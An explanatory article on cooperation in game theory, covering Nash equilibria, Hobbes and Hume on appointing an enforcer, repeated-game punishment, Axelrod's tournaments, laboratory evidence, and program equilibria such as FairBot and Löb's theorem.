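# Cooperation as a Nash Equilibrium and the Use of a Higher Authority to Punish Defectors

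## When cooperation is an equilibrium, and why groups appoint an enforcer

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of it concerns why parties who would all do better by working together often fail to, even when nobody is stupid or malicious. The basic tool for analyzing such cases is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced around 1950. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. If cooperation is an equilibrium, no party gains by cheating alone, and the arrangement can last without enforcement. When it is not, political thinkers since at least the seventeenth century have recommended that the parties give up some of their power to an enforcer, a party, office or program that may then punish whoever stops cooperating.

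In a Nash equilibrium, no member of a group can do better by changing strategy alone. The group can therefore be stuck in an outcome that every member dislikes.

### Three games

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. To cooperate, in this and every other game, is to take the action that is best for the group (here, the two suspects, who do best if both keep quiet). To defect is to take the action that is better for oneself at the group's cost. With the usual payoffs, where higher is better and the first number in each cell goes to the row player:

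| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs, with their conventional letters, are T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the result of mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better reply whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

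Lowering T from 5 to 2 and keeping the other payoffs the same turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate (3 against 2), and the best reply to a defector is still to defect (1 against 0). Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and players who have no wish to cheat may still defect if they don't trust each other to cooperate. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is worth the risk only if q is at least one half. With payoffs of 10, 9, 5 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0, q must be at least five-sixths.

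The public goods game extends the dilemma to many players. In one example, four people start with 20 tokens each and choose how many to contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each token contributed produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping it. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but only 20 if no one contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

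### The argument in three steps

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a short case for appointing an enforcer in *Life 3.0* (2017), his book on the future of life with advanced artificial intelligence. He starts from the idea that parties have an incentive to cooperate when cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which he defines as a situation where anyone who changed strategy would be worse off. The usual definition is slightly weaker and requires only that they would not be better off. The difference matters when a player is indifferent between strategies, because that player has no reason to stick with the current one.

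In a large group, cheats can ruin a collaboration that benefits everyone. Tegmark writes that it may then be in everyone's interest to give some power to a higher level in a hierarchy that can punish the cheats. His examples are citizens who grant a government the power to enforce laws, and body cells that benefit from an immune system that can kill cells that are too uncooperative.

A hierarchy is stable only if its levels are also in equilibrium with each other. Citizens who get too little in return for obeying, for example, may change their strategy and overthrow the government. Tegmark describes the present world, with competing nations and corporations at the top, as one equilibrium. He thinks technology has probably made a world with a single top level an equilibrium too.

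### Hobbes's sword and Hume's rowing boat

The second step is the subject of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English civil wars. His premise is that promises do not bind people whose passions pull the other way: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He rejects three less demanding arrangements. An alliance of a few families gives no security, because a small addition to the other side gives it enough advantage to encourage an attack. A large crowd gives no security if its members each follow their own judgement, because they hinder one another and, without an outside enemy, fight among themselves. A union for a single battle or war dissolves when the war ends. Hobbes concludes that people need a permanent common power, which they create by giving up the right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, each on condition that everyone else does the same.

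That last condition is the prisoner's dilemma in legal dress. No one would disarm alone, and the covenant asks no one to.

Hobbes also takes up the obvious counterexample. Bees and ants live together with no coercive power, so why can't people? He gives six reasons, and the one that matters most here is that among these creatures the common good does not differ from the private, so that each serves the colony by following its own inclination. In modern terms their cooperation is already an equilibrium. People, by contrast, compete for honour and enjoy what they have largely by comparison with others. They also think themselves wiser than those in charge, and can use words to make good look like evil. Their agreement is artificial and needs something besides the agreement to make it last. (Whether Hobbes had his bees right is a matter for biology.)

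Ninety years later, David Hume replied that agreement needs less help than that. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he gives the example of two men rowing a boat. They pull together without having promised each other anything, because each sees that rowing serves his interest as long as the other rows too. Hume argues that respect for property develops in the same way: I leave you your goods because it is in my interest to do so as long as you leave me mine. The convention develops slowly, as people repeatedly experience what happens when it is broken. Even greedy people restrain themselves without outside force, because they gain more under the rule than in a general scramble. Pomona College's course notes *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) describe Hume as agreeing with Hobbes that property rights are human creations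 and with Locke that they can exist without political authority.

How far this answers Hobbes depends on which game people are playing. Rowing is a stag hunt. A rower who stops while the other pulls gets nowhere, so neither is tempted to stop, though each risks rowing alone. But someone who steals from a neighbour who does not steal from him comes out ahead, at least for that day, so a single encounter over property looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Hume's convention survives in disputes over property only because the neighbours will meet again, an idea that game theorists later made precise in the folk theorem on repeated games.

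Hume recognized this gap and proposed magistrates to close it. In *Of the origin of government*, a section of the same *Treatise*, he asks how anyone can break rules that so plainly serve them, and answers that people weigh what is near far above what is remote. The loot from a theft is at hand, while the damage to society is distant and diffuse. Each breach also gives others a reason to follow, because anyone who keeps the rules among people who do not is the "cully", or dupe, of their own integrity, and gets what is now called the sucker's payoff. In a late essay, Hume makes a more awkward concession. He writes that a present temptation usually draws people away from their greater interest, but that in some extraordinary circumstances a man may gain more from fraud or robbery than he loses through the harm to society. Better foresight would prevent the first kind of defection but not the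 second.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and can see that the whole project stops if he fails to do his part. They are in a stag hunt, where everyone's contribution is decisive. A thousand people could not make such an agreement, because they would struggle even to settle on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. They are in a public goods game, where hardly anyone's contribution determines whether the project succeeds.

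Hume also ends up with an enforcer, but his magistrates keep the peace because enforcing the rules is their own best reply, whereas Hobbes's sovereign keeps it because he is strong. Hume argues that people can change their situation but not their natures, and that it is practicable to make justice the most immediate interest of a few people, though not of everyone. Magistrates who have no stake in most disputes, and who are content with their place in society, have a direct interest in seeing justice done and little interest in any injustice. They also decide disputes, which people judge badly in their own case.

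### Trading alignment against punishment

Both philosophers assume that people care about others somewhat, but not enough. Hume argues that if human benevolence or nature's bounty increased enough, justice would become useless. Close friends hold things in common, married couples forget "mine" and "thine", and nobody draws up property rights in air. The prisoner's dilemma lets us calculate how much people would have to care about others.

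Suppose that each player values the other's payoff at α times their own. This alignment weight is 0 for pure self-interest and 1 for equal concern. Facing a cooperator, a player who cooperates now values the outcome at R + αR, which is 3 + 3α. One who defects values it at T + αS, which stays at 5, since the victim gets nothing. Cooperation is at least as good when

α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S) = 2/3.

Below that, the interests of the two are, in a precise sense, too far apart for mutual cooperation to hold by itself. Now add an enforcer who catches a defector with probability p and imposes a fine F. The expected fine pF comes off the value of defecting, and the condition becomes

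pF ≥ (T − R) − α(R − S) = 2 − 3α.

| Alignment weight α | Value of cooperating with a cooperator | Value of defecting on a cooperator | Expected fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Purely selfish players need an expected fine of 2 to cooperate, such as a fine of 4 imposed on half of defectors or a fine of 20 imposed on one in ten. The required expected fine falls to 1 at α = 1/3 and to 0 at α = 2/3, so within this range each increase of 1/3 in alignment reduces it by 1. At the exact thresholds players are indifferent, and above them they strictly prefer to cooperate. A group can therefore sustain cooperation by increasing either alignment or expected punishment.

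Fines can replace alignment only within limits. If defection is invisible, p is zero and no fine helps, so cooperation depends entirely on alignment. If the two players differ in alignment, the enforcer has to set the fine for the less aligned one, because the condition must hold for both. α can also be negative. Hobbes's bees have α = 1, but his men, who can enjoy only what raises them above others, put a negative weight on their neighbours' success. At α = −1/3, the required fine rises to 3.

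Partial alignment can also lead to one player exploiting the other. At α = 1/3 with no fine, a player who faces a defector does better to keep cooperating, which is worth 5/3, than to defect in return, which is worth 4/3. The partner, who has the same concern for others, does better to keep defecting. In the stable outcome, one player cooperates and the other defects, and which one is exploited depends on who gives way first.

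The effect of a fine also depends on which defections the enforcer punishes. Suppose the players are selfish and the expected fine is 3. If only those who defect against a cooperator are fined, T drops from 5 to 2 and the game becomes the stag hunt above. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but two players who already distrust each other can stay at mutual defection, because neither is fined for defecting against a defector. If every defector is fined, mutual defection is worth −2 to each player and a lone cooperator gets 0, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Wrongful fines weaken the deterrent. If the enforcer fines cooperators with probability e, the deterrent is only (p − e)F, because players respond to how much defecting raises their chance of being fined, which is zero when the enforcer punishes at random.

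In the public goods game, the same reasoning implies that a large group needs only slightly more alignment than a small one, which seems at odds with Hume's meadow example. With a multiplier m and n players, a contributed token is worth m/n to the giver, plus α times the (n − 1)m/n that goes to the others. For the four players above, contributing is worthwhile once α reaches 0.5. For a thousand players with the same multiplier, the threshold is about 0.62. But each member must extend that alignment to all 999 others, and Hume describes people as caring most about themselves, less about relations and acquaintances, and least about strangers. He adds that love of family suits people to large societies almost as badly as selfishness does, since it sets each household's interest against the others'. Alignment therefore falls short in large groups, which leaves the fine as the way to sustain cooperation.

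### Who pays for the punishing, and who restrains the punisher

Someone has to impose fines, which takes time and effort, and the defector will resist. Hobbes defines punishment as a harm that public authority inflicts to make people more willing to obey, and he grants in the same chapter that no one can bind themselves not to resist violence. Suppose that in the four-player game a credible threat of punishment costs 4 tokens in all, and each player is expected to pay 1. Those who pay end with 31. A second-order free rider, who contributes fully to the pot but leaves the others to pay for punishing defectors, ends with 32 as long as the threat stays credible without them. If all four decide not to pay, the threat lapses and their payoffs fall back towards 20. Punishment is itself a public good, so providing it creates the same dilemma as contributing to the pot. The group might punish those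 who fail to punish, but that also costs tokens, and each player can again leave the others to pay.

A standing enforcer with the power to tax ends this regress because it can make players pay for enforcement, just as it makes them cooperate. In the two-player game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, so selfish players gain from any working enforcer that charges each of them less than 2. That limit doesn't depend on what enforcement costs, so an enforcer that needs only 0.1 from each player can overcharge them, taking 1.9, and still leave both better off than they were without one.

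Hobbes accepted this knowingly. In his covenant, the subjects promise one another to obey, but the ruler promises nothing. Hobbes argues that once they have set up a monarch, they cannot lawfully cast him off without his permission. Hume thought the real constraint on rulers was their dependence on the people they govern. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he observes that people are so nearly equal in strength that only their own consent could first have brought them under any authority. In an essay summarised in Kingston University's synopsis of his political writings, he notes that even in an established state, force is always on the side of the governed, and rulers have only opinion to support them. That includes the opinion that government is generally advantageous, as well as opinions about who has a right to power and to property.

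That suggests subjects can restrain their rulers, but it gives little reason to expect that they will. Tegmark's third step requires an equilibrium between levels, and in a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A citizen who rebels while the rest obey is punished and changes nothing, so even a thoroughly bad regime can be a Nash equilibrium. Overthrowing it takes many people acting at once, which is a stag hunt for those who would join if they were sure of the others and a public goods game for those who would rather stay home and enjoy the result. To hold the enforcer to the bargain, the subjects therefore have to solve the same kind of problem they appointed it to solve, unless the enforcer, like Hume's magistrates, has its own reasons to keep to the terms.

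## Repeated meetings in Axelrod's tournaments and the laboratory

Two people who expect to deal with each other again can punish a cheat themselves, by refusing to cooperate next time. Hume's neighbours leave each other's goods alone for this reason. We can calculate how likely another meeting must be for this threat to deter cheating.

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after every round there is a probability δ that they play another. This probability, called the discount factor, can also represent impatience, since a player who values the next round at 90% of the present one makes the same choices as a patient player who believes there is a 10% chance that the game will end after each round. Both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round.

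A player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round gets 5 then. The partner never cooperates again, so the best the defector can do afterwards is to keep defecting for 1 a round, which brings the total to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

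δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The comparison is the same if a player defects later. So if there is at least an even chance of another round, mutual grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium in which selfish players cooperate without an enforcer. The lost cooperation works as a fine. A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, an expected loss of 2δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 1/2, this equals the expected fine of 2 that an enforcer would have to impose on selfish players. The injured partner, who carries out the punishment, also loses 2 a round, getting 1 instead of 3 from then on.

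All this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 200, nothing they do in that round affects the future, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 199 can change what happens in round 200, so both defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, however distant.

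### Threats that a player would not carry out

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's strategy may include a punishment that the player would not want to carry out. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are still best replies to each other after any history of play, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed them.

Grim trigger passes this test with selfish players. Once each expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is the best reply.

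Tit for tat, the most famous strategy for this game, fails the test. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects once. If the victim retaliates, as the strategy requires, the two alternate defections and the victim gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). If the victim cooperates instead, both return to 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − δ), which is better whenever δ is above 2/3. But tit for tat is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 2/3, because a less patient player would gain by starting the alternation. So, except when δ is exactly 2/3, players patient enough to be deterred by tit for tat would do better not to retaliate.

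Concern for the other player can also undermine a threat. With an alignment weight above 1/4, a player facing a defector does better by continuing to cooperate than by defecting in return, so grim trigger is no longer credible. At α = 1/3, the players need a different punishment, in which the offender cooperates from then on while the victim defects. Both players would carry out this punishment, and it sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.3, compared with 0.5 for selfish players. Alignment makes cooperation easier here, but only if the players choose a punishment they would be willing to impose.

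### The folk theorem and the overheated prison

Repetition can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes them. A set of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of the outcomes of the single game. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what they could secure with everyone else doing their worst against them, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 1. According to the theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, essentially every feasible and individually rational set of payoffs results from some equilibrium. Versions of the theorem also hold for subgame-perfect equilibria, though when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the strategies may have to reward those who punish.

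One such equilibrium is unfair. Both players cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds the first defects while the second cooperates. The first averages 4 points per round and the second 1.5. The second player accepts this because refusing would bring permanent mutual defection, which is worth only 1 point per round.

Some equilibria are worse. In one thought experiment, 100 prisoners are in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and every prisoner wants it as low as possible. Their bodies repair themselves, so they can't escape by dying. Each prisoner sets the dial to 99, or to 100 if anyone in the previous round set theirs lower than this rule required.

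A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69. In the next round everyone punishes, and the temperature is 100 instead of 99, a loss of 1. Disobeying therefore brings no net gain if δ is at least 0.69. A prisoner who refuses to join in the punishment lowers that round's temperature from 100 to 99.3, but this also breaks the rule, so another round at 100 follows. If δ is at least 0.7, punishing is a best reply too, and the arrangement is subgame perfect. The prisoners keep the room at 99 degrees although they would all prefer 30 and none of them gains anything from the heat. Making them care about each other would not help, since they all have the same payoffs already.

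Many readers find this absurd, and it is absurd as a forecast of what 100 people would do. Players would stay in an equilibrium once they reached it, but that doesn't explain how they would reach it. This equilibrium is also fragile. Two prisoners who keep their dials at 30 hold the temperature at 98.6 even if everyone else chooses 100, so any pair who can trust each other should rebel. Less extreme rules are more robust. If the rule demands 90 degrees, with the same punishment, 15 prisoners must rebel together to end up better off. The example is a poor guide to prisons, but it shows that punishment can sustain a useless or harmful rule as firmly as a good one, provided that people also expect to be punished for failing to punish.

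### Axelrod's two tournaments

Because so many outcomes are equilibria, theory alone does not determine how to play. To find out which strategies do well, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to a tournament, which he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen programs, plus one that chose at random, each played 200 rounds against every entry, including a copy of itself, with the payoffs used above. The program with the highest total score won. Constant mutual cooperation would earn each program 600 points per match, and constant mutual defection would earn each 200.

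Tit for tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points, just ahead of the runner-up's 500. The random program came last with 276. The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are not the first to defect. He credited tit for tat's success to being nice, quick to retaliate, willing to forgive and easy for the other side to understand.

The entrants knew there would be 200 rounds, and at least two of them seem to have acted on it. The programs in second and sixth place each scored 600 to tit for tat's 595 when they met, which is what happens if both sides cooperate for 198 rounds and tit for tat's opponent defects in the last two. So the unravelling began, but it went back only two rounds.

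The main criticism of the result comes from Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015). *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* used the scores from the first tournament to recalculate who would have won under other formats. It divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while the two programs discussed above, which had come second and sixth, won 30% and 25%. With only the eight nice programs in the field, the former sixth came first and tit for tat tied for last, though just a few points in almost 4,800 separated them.

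Tit for tat owed its original victory largely to two weaker programs that Axelrod called kingmakers. It scored 597 against each of them, while the third-place program scored only 158 against one and 433 against the other. Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent does. It came last by number of matches won, and the program with the most wins finished eleventh on points. This is less damaging than it sounds, since the aim in a social dilemma is to do well, not to outscore the other player. The sensitivity of its success to the tournament format is a more serious problem.

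Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and he told entrants how the first had gone. This time, players did not know which move would be the last. The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of ending the match, but Axelrod actually drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries' surviving Fortran code to run on modern computers and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more complex variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

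The results also depended on which programs competed. Knight and his co-authors ran a much larger tournament that included modern strategies. According to *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post announcing their work, tit for tat did not win, and the best of the 1980 entries came sixteenth. Most of the programs that placed higher had been trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a strategy according to the rewards it earns. The general advice held up better than tit for tat itself, since successful programs in the reproduction of the original tournament still tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive.

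Both tournaments made cooperation easy in one respect, because a defection could lose a player far more than it gained. Under the rules of the second, with δ at 0.99654, a defection that ended cooperation for good would gain 2 points and lose about 576 in expected future payoffs. Laboratory experiments cover the harder cases, in which the future is only just valuable enough to sustain cooperation.

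### What people do when cooperation is an equilibrium

In a typical experiment, students play a prisoner's dilemma for money on computers. After each round the computer decides at random whether the pair will play another, with a probability that everyone knows. When the game ends, each student starts a new one with somebody else. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices, in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, which appeared in print in 2018. Two-thirds of the choices come from studies that one or both of them co-wrote, but they report that their main results also hold in the other data.

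By their seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it was. About half therefore defected even when they could have sustained a better outcome than mutual defection. Early experiments had found that the prospect of future rounds made little difference, and the pooled data suggest that this was because people played only one repeated game. For one set of payoffs, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

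Why do people defect when cooperation is an equilibrium? The threshold of 1/2 assumes that the partner is certain to use grim trigger. A real player has to worry about being the only one who cooperates. To see how much this matters, suppose that the partner uses either grim trigger or constant defection. These are the expected totals for the row player:

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
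|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the two equally likely. Adding up each row and multiplying by 1 − δ, the condition is 3 + δ ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ + 1, which simplifies to 5δ ≥ 3. In general terms,

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = 3/5.

The sucker's payoff S plays no part in the threshold of 1/2, but it does affect this one. The calculation also shows what repetition has done to the game. Once δ is above 1/2, the choice between grim trigger and constant defection is a stag hunt, and the confidence in the other player that cooperating requires is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1):

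| δ | Expected rounds | Cooperating with grim trigger | Always defecting against grim trigger | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 5.7 | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 6% |

An experiment with 266 New York University students separated the two thresholds. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined a δ of 1/2 or 3/4 with three different rewards for mutual cooperation, and each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games under a single combination. First-round cooperation developed as follows:

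| Cooperation is … | Games starting in the first 10 rounds of the session | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 29% | 6% |
| an equilibrium but not risk-dominant | 31% | 22% |
| an equilibrium and risk-dominant | 47% | 71% |

Students who began with similar rates of cooperation ended with very different ones. The 71% is itself an average over quite different conditions. The combination most favourable to cooperation reached 85% in first rounds across all its games, while another in which cooperation was also risk-dominant reached only 39%. The survey finds the same pattern in the pooled data, where cooperation is high only when it remains the better choice for a player who seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate. That cooperation is an equilibrium therefore seems close to necessary for it to last among experienced players, but far from sufficient.

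People also punish roughly as the theory assumes. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated participants' strategies or asked for them, most participants used constant defection, grim trigger or tit for tat. Unconditional cooperation was rare.

### Where reciprocity gives out

The most obvious limit on cooperation through repeated play is a short or fixed horizon. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), people cooperated more in games with random endings than in games of the same expected length with a known end. They cooperated about four times as much when each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another (δ = 3/4) as they did in single encounters. Parties who meet only once have no future cooperation to lose, so they need another reason to cooperate, such as being able to inspect each other's strategy beforehand.

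Even rare mistakes can undermine reciprocity. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of carrying out the wrong move, one error sets off alternating retaliation, and a second can either restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough game, each player averages 2.25 a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins, no matter how rare the errors are. When the experimenters reversed one move in eight at random, many human players adapted by waiting for a second or third defection before retaliating, or by returning to cooperation after a while.

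That kind of patience works when players have fairly good information about each other's moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment with a δ of 0.967 in which each player received only a private and unreliable report of the other's move. When the reports were right 90% of the time, 78% of first-round choices were cooperative. At 60% accuracy, the cooperation rate was 44%, almost exactly the rate predicted from the pooled data for people who will never meet again.

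Cooperation is even harder to sustain when people change partners. In theory, strangers can cooperate without knowing who anyone is if whoever meets a defector starts to defect against everybody, a rule called contagion. One defection then spreads through the community until it reaches the original defector. This is an equilibrium in groups that are small enough, but people don't seem to play it. In an experiment with δ = 0.9, fixed pairs cooperated slightly more as they gained experience, while cooperation in groups of 6 and of 14 that changed partners every round soon fell to the level of single encounters. Another experiment found substantial cooperation in groups of four, but its payoffs favoured cooperation even in single encounters, and about a third of the strategies were unconditional cooperation, which doesn't punish defection. Telling people about a partner's past behaviour increased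 cooperation in some experiments, though not always by much.

Large groups struggle to sustain cooperation less because the incentive is too weak than because the punishment falls on everyone, not just the defector. Suppose that in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, everyone stops contributing permanently once anyone fails to contribute. Cooperation is then an equilibrium for four players if δ is at least 0.5, and for a thousand players if δ is at least about 0.62. These thresholds equal the alignment weights that would make contributing worthwhile in a single round. In theory, then, the larger group needs only slightly more patience. But suppose each member accidentally fails to contribute once in a thousand rounds. Cooperation then lasts about 250 rounds on average in the group of four, while the group of a thousand has only a 37% chance of getting through even one round without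 a mistake.

A less severe rule would tolerate some failures, and some members would then take advantage of the tolerance. Between two partners, withholding cooperation hurts only the defector, but a member of a large group who stops contributing hurts everybody. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) therefore stresses what people know about each other and which punishments they can use, and includes legal and coercive enforcement among the models. An enforcer who keeps records and fines only the offender provides the information and targeted punishment that reciprocity among many people lacks, but someone must pay and monitor the enforcer.

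## Programs that read each other before a single meeting

Two charitable funds each have their last $10,000 to give away, so neither can punish the other next year. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it. Each also values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar, but cares nothing for the other town's streets. If both give to climate work, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other supports climate work gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use this example to ask what would change if an AI system managed each fund and the funds published the systems' code, perhaps because donors insisted.

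Game theorists model this as a program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects, and the players cannot intervene after submitting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, with the programs as strategies. The payoffs in the examples below are still 5, 3, 1 and 0.

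### Cooperating with a copy

The oldest solution is a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even without a second meeting or an enforcer. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

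The program avoids two problems that punishment has elsewhere. Its threat is credible, unlike that of a patient tit-for-tat player, because nobody can renegotiate its response after it is submitted. Punishing a defector also doesn't lower the punisher's payoff, since defecting is the better reply to a defector in a single prisoner's dilemma.

The program's weakness is that it requires an exact match. In an episode of the podcast AXRP, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space breaks it, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of putting the cooperative case first. Two players who had the same idea and both wanted to cooperate then get 1 each. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and expect a world of such programs to resemble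 "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but even that would be difficult for the two funds, because each system might need code for its own causes.

It would be better to judge the other program by what it does. The obvious method is to run it, but if both programs do this, each run of one starts a run of the other, and neither ever reaches a decision.

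### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress with FairBot, a program that looks for a proof of what the other program will do instead of running it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Arithmetic can be used this way because statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never gets the sucker's payoff.

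What two FairBots do to each other is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. It concerns statements of the form "if X has a proof, then X is true". One might expect a reliable set of axioms to prove every such statement, but it can prove one only when it can also prove X itself. For FairBot, the argument runs as follows:

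1. Let X be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent does. Here the opponent is FairBot, so if X has a proof, X is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this much from the code alone.
3. By Löb's theorem, X itself therefore has a proof.
4. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. They add that it still holds if the two programs are written in different programming languages and even, within limits, if they use different axioms.

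The choice of default action matters a great deal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. This program defects against its own copy, though its rule sounds more generous, because the same argument now yields a proof of defection. It cooperates with a FairBot that searches only proofs up to a given length, and gets 0. The two programs must make opposite moves because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and any proof about them into an equally long proof. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot is the one that defects.

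The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. The resource limit may still have to be very high, and Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations could be intractably long.

They also object that FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when it could earn 5 by defecting. To cooperate, their PrudentBot also requires a proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with an unconditional cooperator. To readers who find this ruthless, they reply that one could describe a cold virus as an unconditional cooperator, since it does not mutate into something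 worse, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

### Cooperating on a simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulating the other program and found a simple way to stop the regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and every program up the chain copies that cooperation. With ε at 1%, the chain averages 100 runs, and it ends in cooperation with probability 1.

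An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. At an ε of 1%, the defector averages 1.04.

Opponents that defect only occasionally are harder to deter. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q, and its real and simulated runs draw their random numbers independently. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's average payoff is

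1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

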